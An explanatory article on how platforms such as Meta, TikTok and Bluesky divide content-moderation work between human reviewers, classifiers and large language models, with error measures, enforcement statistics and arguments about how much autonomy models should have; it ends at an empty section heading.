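# Content moderation by humans and language models: how much enforcement should be left to the model

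## How models and human reviewers share the work today

Content moderation means finding posts, videos and accounts that break an online platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Enforcement means acting on a violation by removing or hiding a post, or by restricting or disabling an account. On large platforms, software checks almost everything that users upload. Human reviewers, who work for the platform or a contractor, decide a much smaller number of cases, mostly ones where the software's result is unclear or a user has complained.

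For most of the past decade, the software consisted largely of classifiers, which are models trained on examples labelled by people to score content for one kind of violation, such as nudity or spam. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can instead take a platform's written rule along with a post and return a decision, with reasons if the platform wants them. This is close to what a human reviewer does, and in 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to give AI systems decisions that its reviewers used to make. People who run or study moderation disagree about how far this should go, and much of the disagreement concerns where in the process a model acts and who checks its decision afterwards.

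### One reported post

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbourhood shop with the caption "someone should burn this place down". Platforms would handle the post differently, but their public descriptions give a fair idea of the process.

The first check is matching. The platform computes a hash of the image, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with hashes of known illegal material. The shop photograph matches none of them. Matching requires no judgment about meaning, because somebody has already judged the original. Bluesky (2026), a social network with about 41 million users, says in its transparency report for 2025 that it uses such matching for child sexual abuse material, partly to spare moderators from seeing it.

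Classifiers then score the post on a scale from 0 to 1. The nudity classifier gives it a score near zero, and the violent-threat classifier gives it, say, 0.55. If the platform automatically removes posts above 0.95 and ignores those below 0.30, this one falls between the two thresholds. Bluesky uses a similar split. It may act immediately on high-confidence signals, but it sends less certain flags to a moderator before acting on the post.

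A platform that uses LLMs for enforcement would usually bring one in at this gap. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of research and industry practice, that running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Small, fast models therefore screen most posts, and the LLM gets selected grey-area cases such as sarcasm or complicated harassment. According to the company text in allAfrica's *Kenya*, TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or about 460 million a day. For the shop post, the LLM receives the image, the caption, perhaps the surrounding thread, and the text of the policy on threats. It might return "probably a threat" with low confidence, because the caption could also be a bad joke about the shop's prices.

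Meanwhile another user has reported the post, and the report joins a queue. Bluesky offers 39 reasons for a report, and the user's choice determines which specialised team receives it. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* documents a review tool, Ozone, that lets a moderator label the post, take it down, or escalate the report to senior review with a note. For a takedown, the moderator records the policy and the severity. An LLM may also help here by summarising a long thread or a video transcript and drafting the explanation the user will get. The reviewer of the shop post cannot tell whether the author means it, and escalates the report to a specialist in threats. The specialist notices that the same account posted the owner's home address a day earlier, and removes the post.

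The account then receives a penalty. Since November 2025 Bluesky has graded violations as low, moderate, high or critical, with penalties that rise from warnings and short suspensions to permanent bans. The company's report is inconsistent about critical violations. In one passage a critical violation leads to a permanent ban on the first offence, while another allows up to four before a ban. An experienced reviewer would ask a colleague which is right, whereas a model given both passages as its policy might simply apply one of them to thousands of cases.

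The last step is the appeal. In a filing with the state of California, TikTok commits to notifying people when it removes their content or account, explaining why, and giving them a way to appeal. If the author of the shop post appeals, someone reviews the post again and either restores it or confirms the removal. Without an appeal, a mistake at any earlier step will probably go unnoticed.

### A trained score and a written rule

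Developers train the classifier in this example on a large number of posts that people have marked as threatening or harmless, adjusting the model until its scores match those labels. The platform's rule on threats affects the classifier only through the labels, because the classifier is never given the rule itself.

If the platform now extends the rule to cover threats against animals, such posts in the old training data will still be labeled "harmless". People have to find and relabel them, collect new examples, retrain the model, choose a new threshold and test the result. Trainers also have to teach the change to reviewers, who may work in several countries and for several contractors. With an LLM, the policy team adds a sentence to the instructions sent with each post, and the new wording applies from the next post onwards.

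The bigger gain may be that the team can test a rule before adopting it. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts write a rule and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for the ambiguous wording that caused the disagreement, and rewrite it. They repeat the test until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI claimed that this cuts the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive and OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, has compared the older practice to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel" (Bernard 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reporting from a Stanford conference).

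The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is. A golden set contains only the cases that a few experts thought of, and a rule that works on those can still fail on posts they didn't anticipate. The procedure measures agreement with the experts' labels, so if the experts share a blind spot, the model will be marked correct for making the same mistakes.

An LLM may also apply a rule with undesired biases introduced by its training, as OpenAI warned. Kath and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2025) that found opposite biases in different model families. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions, marked too few posts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had been further trained on human feedback, marked too many. The direction of each bias held across datasets and prompts. These models are old, and the size of the effect may be quite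 different in current ones. But a platform that switches LLMs may change its enforcement even if its policy stays the same.

Platforms also have to trade the speed of rule changes against cost. For large volumes of content, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's decisions to train a much smaller model. This model is cheaper to run because a large model no longer has to read the policy each time, but it is a classifier again, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. The LLM can produce the labels quickly, which shortens the delay without eliminating it.

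### From classifiers to models that follow a supplied policy

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to Bernard. OpenAI's post of August 2023 was an early public proposal from an AI developer to have a general-purpose LLM read the content instead. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports that OpenAI found GPT-4 better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. A company spokeswoman said that some customers already used the model for moderation but had not agreed to be named.

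In January 2025, Meta announced that LLMs would provide "a second opinion on some content". TikTok later wrote in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it was piloting LLMs in moderation to improve accuracy and speed.

By then some developers had concluded that a general-purpose chatbot was the wrong tool. Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, another former Facebook employee, built a smaller model, CoPE, for this one task. They trained it on example posts paired with different content policies and the outcome under each policy. Because the correct answer depends on the policy, the model should learn to apply the policy it is given rather than a general notion of what is offensive. Willner told the Stanford conference that CoPE is cheaper to run than the leading models and less influenced by prior conceptions. He co-founded the company that sells it, so these claims need outside testing. OpenAI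 released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models for the same purpose, in October 2025. Their weights are open, so a platform can run them on its own machines with its own policy.

### Five degrees of autonomy

In content moderation, a model's autonomy is the extent to which its decisions take effect without a person approving them first. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the term "AI moderation" causes a lot of confusion in the debate because it can refer to any of them. Some of the examples below involve classifiers or simpler software, but an LLM could fill the same role.

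1. The model advises. It supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Bluesky treats its less certain automated flags this way.
2. The model gives a second opinion. A reviewer or another system has reached a decision, and the model checks it. Disagreement can hold up the action or send the case to someone else. Meta's announcement of January 2025 belongs here.
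3. The model acts and a person checks afterwards. During 2025 Bluesky's software put a "needs-review" label on about 370,000 accounts that showed signs of mass spam or bulk abuse. The label holds the account in check for the time being, and moderators then decide what to do with it.
4. The model acts and only an appeal reaches a person. When someone reports a user-made list on Bluesky, software checks the title and description for toxic terms and, if it finds them, hides the list from everyone but its creator. The creator can change the wording and appeal, and a moderator looks at the case then.
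5. The model also decides the appeal. Bluesky rules this out by sending every appeal to a person, so the example has to be an invented one: a user contests a spam label, the model reads the post again together with the user's explanation, confirms the label and closes the case.

A platform can use different degrees for different decisions. Bluesky appears in four of the five entries. It rules out one of those degrees and chooses among the other three based on the type of violation and the software's confidence level. The degree also doesn't reflect how much damage a mistake can do. An automatic "adult" label on a holiday photograph and an automatic permanent ban both belong to the fourth degree if a person reviews them only on appeal, though the ban is much more serious.

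### Counting mistakes

Comparing a model with a reviewer requires a few measures. In the invented example below, users upload 10,000 posts, 200 of which break a rule, and the platform's system acts on 180.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| System leaves it up | 50 | 9,770 | 9,820 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks a rule, here 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. (Some platforms count views instead of posts, so a violation counts for more when more people see it.) Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, here 150 of 180, or 83 per cent. The other 30 are wrongful removals, or false positives. Recall is the share of all violations that the system acted on, here 150 of 200, or 75 per cent. The 50 it left up are missed violations, or false negatives.

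Accuracy is not very informative when only 200 posts in 10,000 break a rule. The system judges 9,920 of them correctly, but a system that never acted would still be correct on 9,800. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the same system, with the same error rates on violating and non-violating posts, moves to a community where only 20 posts in 10,000 break a rule, it acts correctly on 15 and wrongly on about 31, and its precision drops from 83 per cent to about a third. A precision figure from one platform, language or type of violation therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

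Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right in nine out of ten of the decisions it makes with 90 per cent confidence. If the system in the table had reported 95 per cent confidence for each of its 180 actions, it would have been overconfident, because only 83 per cent were right. When a platform acts at once on confident decisions and sends the rest to reviewers, an overconfident model causes more mistakes to be enforced without review.

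All four measures require reference labels, the decisions treated as correct for scoring. The table is based on assumed labels for all 10,000 posts. A real platform has to pay people to judge a sample, and they will disagree about some of it. Recall is usually the most expensive measure to estimate, because the missed violations are scattered among thousands of posts that nobody has flagged.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. Bluesky's users upload about half a million posts with images or video a day. The company calculates that if the automatic labels were wrong for 1 per cent of these posts, up to 5,000 a day would have the wrong label or lack the right one.

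### TikTok

TikTok publishes quarterly totals of the videos it removes worldwide. The figures below come from press notices based on its reports: The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh* for the second quarter of 2025, two notices on the South African site IT-Online for the following winter, and allAfrica for the second quarter of 2026. The percentages in the first three rows were calculated from the totals.

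| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Automated share | Reinstated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 164 million | 87% | 7.4 million | The Daily Star |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million | IT-Online |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million | IT-Online |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 6.3 million | allAfrica |

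The jump came between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when removals outside the automated count fell from about 22.7 million to 6.0 million while the total rose. TikTok may have started using new models or changed what it counts as automated, and the totals don't show which. They also don't show how much LLMs contributed, because TikTok's category, "trend models and AI moderation", covers more than one technique.

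People still handle what TikTok's press service describes as more complex and disputed cases, including videos that users have reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. TikTok took down 99.5 per cent of the removed videos before any user had reported them, so reported videos make up a small part of the removals there.

The workforce has shrunk too. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2024, according to its filing under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to publish such numbers (Kroet 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish experts*). In August 2025 TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bernard. By the first half of 2026 the EU figure was 3,738, a fall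 of 41 per cent in two years, according to the latest filing (Hutchinson 2026, *TikTok continues to add users in EU*). That was 64 more than in the previous half-year, so the European cuts had ended by the time automation jumped worldwide. The same filing reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, compared with 93.8 per cent for all actions in the second half of 2025. It is odd that the European share hardly moved while the worldwide share rose by ten points, although the two measure different things.

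According to Social Media Today, TikTok said it had confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the EU as correct for the second half of 2025. This figure measures precision against the company's own reference labels. TikTok's reinstatements are a reason for some caution about it. In the last quarter of 2025 the company restored 8.4 million videos worldwide, equal to 4.8 per cent of those it removed, and these include only mistakes that came up for another review. The two figures cover different regions and different content, and some of the restored videos may have been removed in earlier quarters, so they do not strictly conflict. But if wrongful removals were as rare worldwide as the EU figure suggests, one would expect fewer reinstatements. Neither figure measures recall, the share of violating content that TikTok catches.

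### Bluesky and some narrower uses

Bluesky applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, 95.34 per cent of them by software, but most of these have little to do with judging speech. Bluesky permits adult content if it carries a label, and it sends every image and video to an outside company, Hive, whose results automatically become labels. The labels "adult" and "suggestive" make up 14.2 million of the total.

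Speech is handled in almost the opposite way. Moderators applied practically all of the 295,000 "rude" labels, the 60,000 for intolerance and the 16,000 for threats. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* states the principle that automated systems catch spam networks, child exploitation and coordinated attacks, and trained people decide whatever needs context or cultural understanding. Even within one category, automated systems can catch content that people then make decisions about, since 98.9 per cent of the 30,236 takedowns for child safety involved human review.

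Automated takedowns on Bluesky are nearly always permanent, while a person was involved in nearly all of the 13,192 temporary suspensions. Bluesky says it automates takedowns only for clear-cut violations, chiefly spam and other bad-faith activity, where a cooling-off period would serve no purpose. That policy is sensible if the signals are as reliable as Bluesky believes, but the rare genuine user whom the software mistakes for a bot has no remedy except to appeal.

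Bluesky has tried milder measures where it is less sure. In October 2025 it began an experiment that detects toxic, spammy or off-topic replies and puts those from strangers behind an extra click, so that they stay readable "in case we get it wrong". Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79 per cent. Because people report what they see, hiding replies would reduce reports even if the software had picked some of the wrong ones. The drop may still be evidence of a better experience, as the company believes. Outside tests of Bluesky's coverage are needed to show how much rule-breaking it misses altogether.

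At other companies, the LLM affects users less directly. Google vets social media posts for "Perspectives", a carousel in some of its search results. An AI rater compares each post with the instructions for the topic, using a prompt with clear positive and negative examples, and people check its outputs and feed back corrections. A mistake can keep a post out of the carousel or let a bad one in, but it does not delete the post from the platform where it appeared. Sony PlayStation used LLMs to write training examples for its classifiers, not to make decisions about users. The classifiers had been marking friendly remarks about minority groups as discriminatory, because the old training data mentioned those groups mostly in abuse. With more varied examples, wrongful flags fell without a matching rise in missed violations, one of Sony's engineers told the Stanford conference. Bernard describes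 both cases.

### AI developers as enforcers

Companies that build LLMs have to enforce usage policies on what people ask their models to do and on what the models produce. Unlike posts on a social network, conversations with a chatbot are normally private, so no bystander can report them and detection has to rely more on software. OpenAI stated in its 2023 post that it used GPT-4 both to develop content policy and to make moderation decisions. People were to monitor, validate and refine the results, and to spend the time they saved on the difficult edge cases that most help to improve a policy. OpenAI did not specify which decisions took effect before a person had seen them, so its system could fall anywhere from the first to the fourth degree of autonomy on the scale above. It also gave no count of enforcement actions or successful appeals in that post, which makes its account of its own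 practice harder to check than the reports from TikTok and Bluesky.

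## The case for letting models enforce first

People who want a model to make the first decision tend to start by pointing out that, without one, often nobody makes a decision at all. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that some posts flagged by users on Facebook and Instagram never got human review. Meta said its criteria for review included how likely a post was to pose a serious threat and how many people would probably see it. A hateful comment in a small group was therefore a poor candidate for review, however much it mattered to the person it was about. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, complained that the platforms did not even evaluate its reports of hateful content.

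A model that reads every report can make a fair number of mistakes and still find more violations than would be found if the reports went unread. The argument is weaker for wrongful removals, because leaving a report unread doesn't remove an innocent post. Defenders of model enforcement therefore have to show that models are also accurate in what they remove. Meta is the largest company to have adopted this view, and most of the public evidence for it comes from Meta.

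### What Meta announced in March 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools are built on LLMs, and the contractors have included Accenture. Meta said it would deploy the systems only once it had seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement".

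Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a policy page from the same week, sets a stricter requirement. A system must do better in all of the company's tests before Meta moves to what it calls AI-first enforcement, where the system makes the first decision and people handle selected cases. Meta also compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes any real ones.

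The experienced reviewers seem to supply the reference labels, while the system only has to beat the current mix of classifiers and ordinary reviewers. Suppose the experienced reviewers judge 1,000 posts and the current mix agrees with them on 850. A new system that agrees on 880 would pass, although it disagrees on 120. This standard is reasonable because no platform can put its best reviewers on every post, but it is low wherever the current mix performs badly.

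Meta considers technology better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as illicit drug sales and scams. It says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", such as reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

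Under these commitments, someone who loses an account can get a person's decision on appeal, but Meta does not promise that a person will approve the decision before the account is disabled. Nor does it promise that a person will decide an appeal over the removal of a single post, only that users can still appeal. The model could therefore have the fourth degree of autonomy described earlier when it disables accounts, with a person involved only on appeal, and the fifth when it removes posts, with the model deciding the appeal as well.

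In the same announcement, Meta introduced an AI support assistant, which usually answers in under five seconds. It can report a scam for a user, explain why Meta took a post down and show the options for appeal. If a model wrongly removes a user's post, the first help the user is offered may therefore come from another AI system.

### Meta's own test results

Meta published these results in March and called the tests early.

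| Area | Result claimed by Meta | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much violating content found, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower | Meta's review teams |
| Scams that trick people into giving away login details | 5,000 attempts a day found and stopped | Existing review teams, none of which had caught them |
| Impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Reports before the change |
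| Advertisements | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Views before the wider test |
| Languages | Languages spoken by 98% of people online | About 80 languages before |

All of these figures are Meta's own, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Meta did not publish the test sets or error counts with them. In the week after the announcement, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential for "significant benefits" but urged Meta to share its test results with the public and offered to assess the systems independently.

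The result for adult solicitation is the most impressive of the five, if it is right. A platform can find more violations by acting on weaker suspicion, but it then also removes more innocent posts. Suppose the review teams remove 100 posts, 80 of them correctly. On Meta's figures, the model would correctly remove 160. If "rate of mistakes" means the share of removals that were wrong, that share would fall from 20 per cent to 8, or from 20 wrongful removals to about 14. Telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient could not improve both numbers, so the model would have to be better at distinguishing violations from innocent posts.

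Meta's examples give some idea of how a model might manage this. In one case its AI detected that someone had logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone, but together they suggested a stolen account. In another case the AI identified a fake shop from a genuine logo combined with unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. A person could make the same connections if the platform gathered the facts on one screen and allowed enough time, but reviewers with long queues often have neither.

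The other results are harder to interpret. Without an estimate of the daily total, we can't tell whether 5,000 login scams a day is most of them or very few. The fall in impersonation reports concerns the most impersonated celebrities, so it may mean little for an ordinary user whose photographs a scammer has copied.

### The Financial Times report of June 2026

By June, Meta seemed to be moving much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that LLMs had already taken over about half of the company's human review requests. By the end of 2026, they were to handle nine out of ten of these requests for certain types of content. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes these figures to four people familiar with the plans, and Meta has not published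 them.

Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on when Meta replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this to 2025. iFeng says it happened "this year", meaning 2026, as does Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*. The later date is much more plausible, because in March 2026 Meta was still describing early tests and a transition that was mostly still to come.

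The 90 per cent figure refers only to review requests for some types of content. Social Media Today presented it as a plan to replace staff with AI, which would make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) was more accurate in describing a plan to reroute review requests to LLMs.

The share of requests a model handles can be much larger than the share of work it saves. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 requests about one type of content, of which 900 are easy and take half a minute each, while 100 are hard and take five minutes each. A model that takes over the easy ones handles 90 per cent of the requests but saves only 450 of the 950 minutes of work, or 47 per cent. The company would still need more than half of its reviewers' time, even before it assigned anyone to check the model.

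The same report contains a second set of test results from Meta, which again nobody outside the company has checked. In preliminary tests since March, LLMs on average made 13 per cent fewer errors than people when enforcing the rules and found 10 per cent more actual violations. These gains are modest compared with the March figures for adult solicitation. If the two sets measure errors in the same way and the average includes adult solicitation, LLMs must have made only small gains in some other areas, or even done worse than people. The averages are probably a better guide to what Meta can expect across its rules, since companies tend to announce their best results first.

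Meta also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own Muse Spark. Because models differ in their biases, a system that passed its tests with Gemini would have to pass them again with Muse Spark. Accounts of the report do not link the 13 and 10 per cent figures to either model.

In early November it was still unclear whether Meta would reach 90 per cent by the end of the year. The company had not published how many requests LLMs handle, and its regular enforcement data appear with a delay. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contains figures for the second half of 2025, before most of the change, and the report now comes out only twice a year.

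Meta has continued to automate despite embarrassing mistakes. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported that Meta had restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida that autumn, and each time blamed errors in its systems. Such errors could come from an old classifier as easily as from an LLM, and a few prominent cases reveal little about the overall error rate. But they show that Meta's automated systems can restrict a political campaign during an election season before anyone at the company notices the mistake.

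### Speed, languages and consistency

Apart from Meta's figures, there are general reasons to expect a model to do some of this work better. One is speed, which matters most when harm happens quickly. A fake shop might start advertising on a Friday evening, collect card details all weekend and disappear on Monday morning. If a reviewer reaches the report on Monday afternoon, even a correct decision will protect no one, and the scammer may already have opened another shop with different wording. A model that acted sooner could prevent more harm, even if it were somewhat less accurate than the reviewer.

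An LLM can in principle respond to the new wording as soon as the policy team describes it in the instructions. According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals, which may lose part of this advantage. Such training should help a model follow the existing rules, including reviewers' unwritten habits in applying them. But if Meta changes a rule, the model may still partly follow the old one, much as a classifier would. Meta would have to test each change to see how much flexibility remains.

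Meta's claim about languages compares a share of people for the new systems with a number of languages for the old ones. The 80 or so languages it covered before presumably included the largest, so most people online may already have had some coverage. The gain would then go to a smaller group, though one that platforms have often served badly. To review posts in a language with few speakers, a platform has to recruit people who know it, and it may suddenly need many more of them when violence breaks out. Meta says its systems can add capacity in any language as needed.

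Aswad and colleagues also hope for better moderation in low-resource languages, which have little written text for training models. That shortage probably also makes an LLM less reliable in those languages. Meta's 98 per cent figure describes where its systems can operate, but Meta gave no accuracy figures by language. Even so, an unreliable model that sends possible threats to a reviewer may be an improvement where previously nobody could read the posts. The case for letting it remove those posts by itself is much weaker.

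Models are more consistent than human reviewers, which is perhaps the least appreciated argument for letting them enforce first. Two reviewers at different contractors may disagree about whether "someone should burn this place down" is a threat, and the same reviewer may decide differently at the end of a shift. A model given the same post and policy will usually give much the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the policy team can correct the instructions, rerun the model on past decisions and restore the posts it wrongly removed. Correcting a misunderstanding shared by thousands of reviewers takes far longer, and scattered individual mistakes are hard to find.

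The drawback of consistency is that a model repeats its mistake everywhere until somebody notices. A reviewer who misreads a slang term may remove a few dozen harmless posts in a week, but a model that makes the same mistake may remove every post containing the term. The case for letting models enforce first therefore depends on how quickly the platform detects such errors. Meta says that it evaluates every deployed model continuously and can adjust it quickly, but it has published no figures on how long this takes.

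### Sparing reviewers traumatic material

Besides accuracy, another reason to automate the moderation of graphic content is that reviewing violence and sexual abuse all day can harm moderators. Platforms have tried to make the work more bearable. In a 2020 US settlement, Meta agreed to provide its moderators with mental health counselling, according to RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026). Meta also lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but a recent Australian study cited by *The Repost* questioned whether these techniques work.

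The settlement is evidence of a recognised problem, but it does not measure how many reviewers become ill or how badly. The doubts about blurring strengthen the case for models, because if blurring gives reviewers little protection, the surest way to protect them is to show them fewer images.

Automation should reduce people's total exposure to disturbing material, because a reviewer's decision normally settles one case, whereas a labelled example can help a model decide many. Some exposure will remain, because people also have to prepare and test the models. The Repost notes that annotators for ChatGPT have had to classify distressing images and text. A man who tested safety guardrails for Meta described "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". The people who remain may also see worse material on average, since the platform will want them to label the most disturbing and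 ambiguous cases.

This argument supports a lower bar than Meta's. Meta's rule would exclude a model that was only as accurate as reviewers at recognising graphic violence, yet a platform that cared about its reviewers would have good reason to use it. The platform could even accept slightly more mistakes if they were easy to reverse. But the argument applies only to material that harms the people who look at it, so it gives no reason to let a model judge political insults or doubtful jokes.

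The reviewers may not think the change helps them either. Contractors are the first to lose work when Meta does not renew a contract, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta did not say how much of its contract workforce it might cut. If Meta mainly wanted to protect reviewers, it would probably offer them other work, such as appeals, along with the change.

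### Cost or quality

The Financial Times's sources gave cost as another motive, saying that using LLMs to review posts and ads could save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its AI spending. Meta denies that cost is the reason. In a statement relayed by UDN's *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, it said it wanted to use fast-improving technology to enforce its rules better, and repeated that a system must consistently beat current methods before being deployed.

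Cost probably plays some part, judging by what Meta has done elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the company had cut more than 30,000 employees since 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays a Reuters report on an internal plan under which many teams could shrink by 60 per cent, with AI doing much of the daily work. According to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), Meta also planned in 2025 to have AI assess the privacy and safety risks of new features, which human evaluators had done almost entirely until then. Moderation looks like one part of a company-wide effort to do more with fewer people. Meta's test results could still be correct, since a cheaper method can also be better.

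Low cost can even improve enforcement. Suppose a reviewer's decision costs 20 cents and a model's costs one cent. For a million dollars, a platform can buy 5 million decisions from reviewers or 100 million from the model. It could use the savings to read reports it used to ignore, check each removal a second time, or consider appeals more carefully. The case for models is strongest if the platform spends the savings this way. The Financial Times's sources instead describe savings that would help pay for AI development, so users would benefit only from whatever improvement the models themselves bring.

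A platform can also save money by enforcing less. Roberts, a critic quoted in Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance*, asked why a company would pay so many moderators if it saw no reason to moderate harmful content rigorously. Enforcing less also reduces wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75 per cent after January 2025, when Meta set out to allow more speech. Meta had also narrowed its proactive searches to illegal content and the most severe violations. Some of the drop may reflect fewer attempts to enforce, so it is weak evidence that the technology improved. The claim that LLMs find 10 per cent more violations therefore matters as much to Meta's case as the claim that they make 13 per cent fewer errors. If both claims hold up, the reduction in errors is not merely a result of enforcing less.

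The motive would matter less if someone else ran the tests. Meta chooses and marks them and decides when a system has passed, while a delay could cost it a great deal of money. Some employees have told the Financial Times that the rollout is too fast. The reported target for the end of the year adds to the pressure, because a company cannot know when a system will meet a performance condition. The target may be only a forecast, but if the models still fall short for some type of content in December, Meta will have to miss the target or break its own rule. Outsiders will not be able to tell which it did unless it publishes the results.

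## The case for dividing cases by difficulty and cost of error

Meta's condition for AI-first enforcement compares averages, which can hide a group of cases that a model handles badly. Suppose a model errs on 2 per cent of spam cases and 30 per cent of possible threats, while reviewers err on 5 per cent of both. If spam makes up 95 per cent of the cases and possible threats make up the rest, the model's overall error rate is 3.4 per cent, which is lower than the reviewers' rate. But a platform that gave the model every case would make six times as many mistakes about threats as it would with reviewers. If the model took only the spam and reviewers took the threats, the overall error rate would fall to about 2.2 per cent.

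Some researchers therefore want the model to decide the cases it is likely to get right and people to decide the rest. Bluesky already does a coarse version of this by automating spam takedowns and leaving threats to its moderators. A finer division requires estimating how likely the model is to be wrong about each post and judging how much harm a mistake would do.

### Easy and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, objects to judging models by accuracy alone. Most cases are easy. They have a clear answer, and users mainly want the platform to reach it correctly and quickly. In a hard case, reasonable people disagree about the answer, so it is unclear whose decision should count as correct. Huang notes that the US Supreme Court was divided in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases it decided over 20 years. A platform can't expect its reviewers to agree more often than that on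 comparable questions. For hard cases, Huang therefore cares more about whether the platform gives good reasons and whether the user has a say.

A case can be hard because facts are missing. "William is such a Cheesehead" is affectionate when said to a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognise an old slur. A case can also be hard because the rule is vague. Meta once removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels under a ban on "support or praise" for dangerous people, and its Oversight Board found that the rule gave no examples of either. Sometimes two rules or values conflict, as when Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War for child nudity and later restored it for its historical importance. A decision can also follow the wording of a rule and still seem wrong. Facebook removed a comment that called another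 user a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the rules but overturned it because it went against Meta's values and human rights law.

More information would help only with the first kind of difficulty. A vague rule needs rewriting, and the other two kinds require a choice between values. Huang wants trained experts to make that choice because they have the time and skill to give reasons the losing side might accept.

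Huang would leave the easy cases to classifiers rather than LLMs, because classifiers already handle categories such as child sexual abuse material and copyright violations well, and they are faster and cheaper. In Huang's proposed workflow, classifiers first sort posts by category and decide the easy categories. An LLM screens only the categories that tend to produce hard cases, such as hate speech and incitement to violence, and sends the posts it classifies with low confidence to human reviewers. The reviewers decide those posts and the appeals, while the LLM looks up background for them and drafts explanations for users. Experts take the most important cases and those that users still dispute.

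The cost part of this argument has weakened quickly. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a comment in about a tenth of a second and can process 40,000 comments per dollar. But a simple classifier trained on labels from the same collection of comments was more accurate. Given one toxic and one harmless comment at random, it scored the toxic one higher 91 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the commercial model, which had no such training. Huang's advice to keep classifiers for settled rules still looks sound, though now more for their accuracy than their price.

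Using an LLM to draft explanations for experts' decisions is riskier than it looks. Huang cites evidence that LLMs can write good explanations once a person tells them the outcome, even for posts they may misunderstand on their own. This saves experts time, but the plausible argument the user receives may not be the expert's actual reason. An expert would at least have to check the draft.

Difficulty alone also shouldn't determine who decides a case, because it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Spam bans are usually easy to decide, but someone banned by mistake may lose years of photographs and contacts. A wrong decision about a doubtful joke may matter to almost nobody, even if the joke is very hard to judge.

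### When a review is worth its cost

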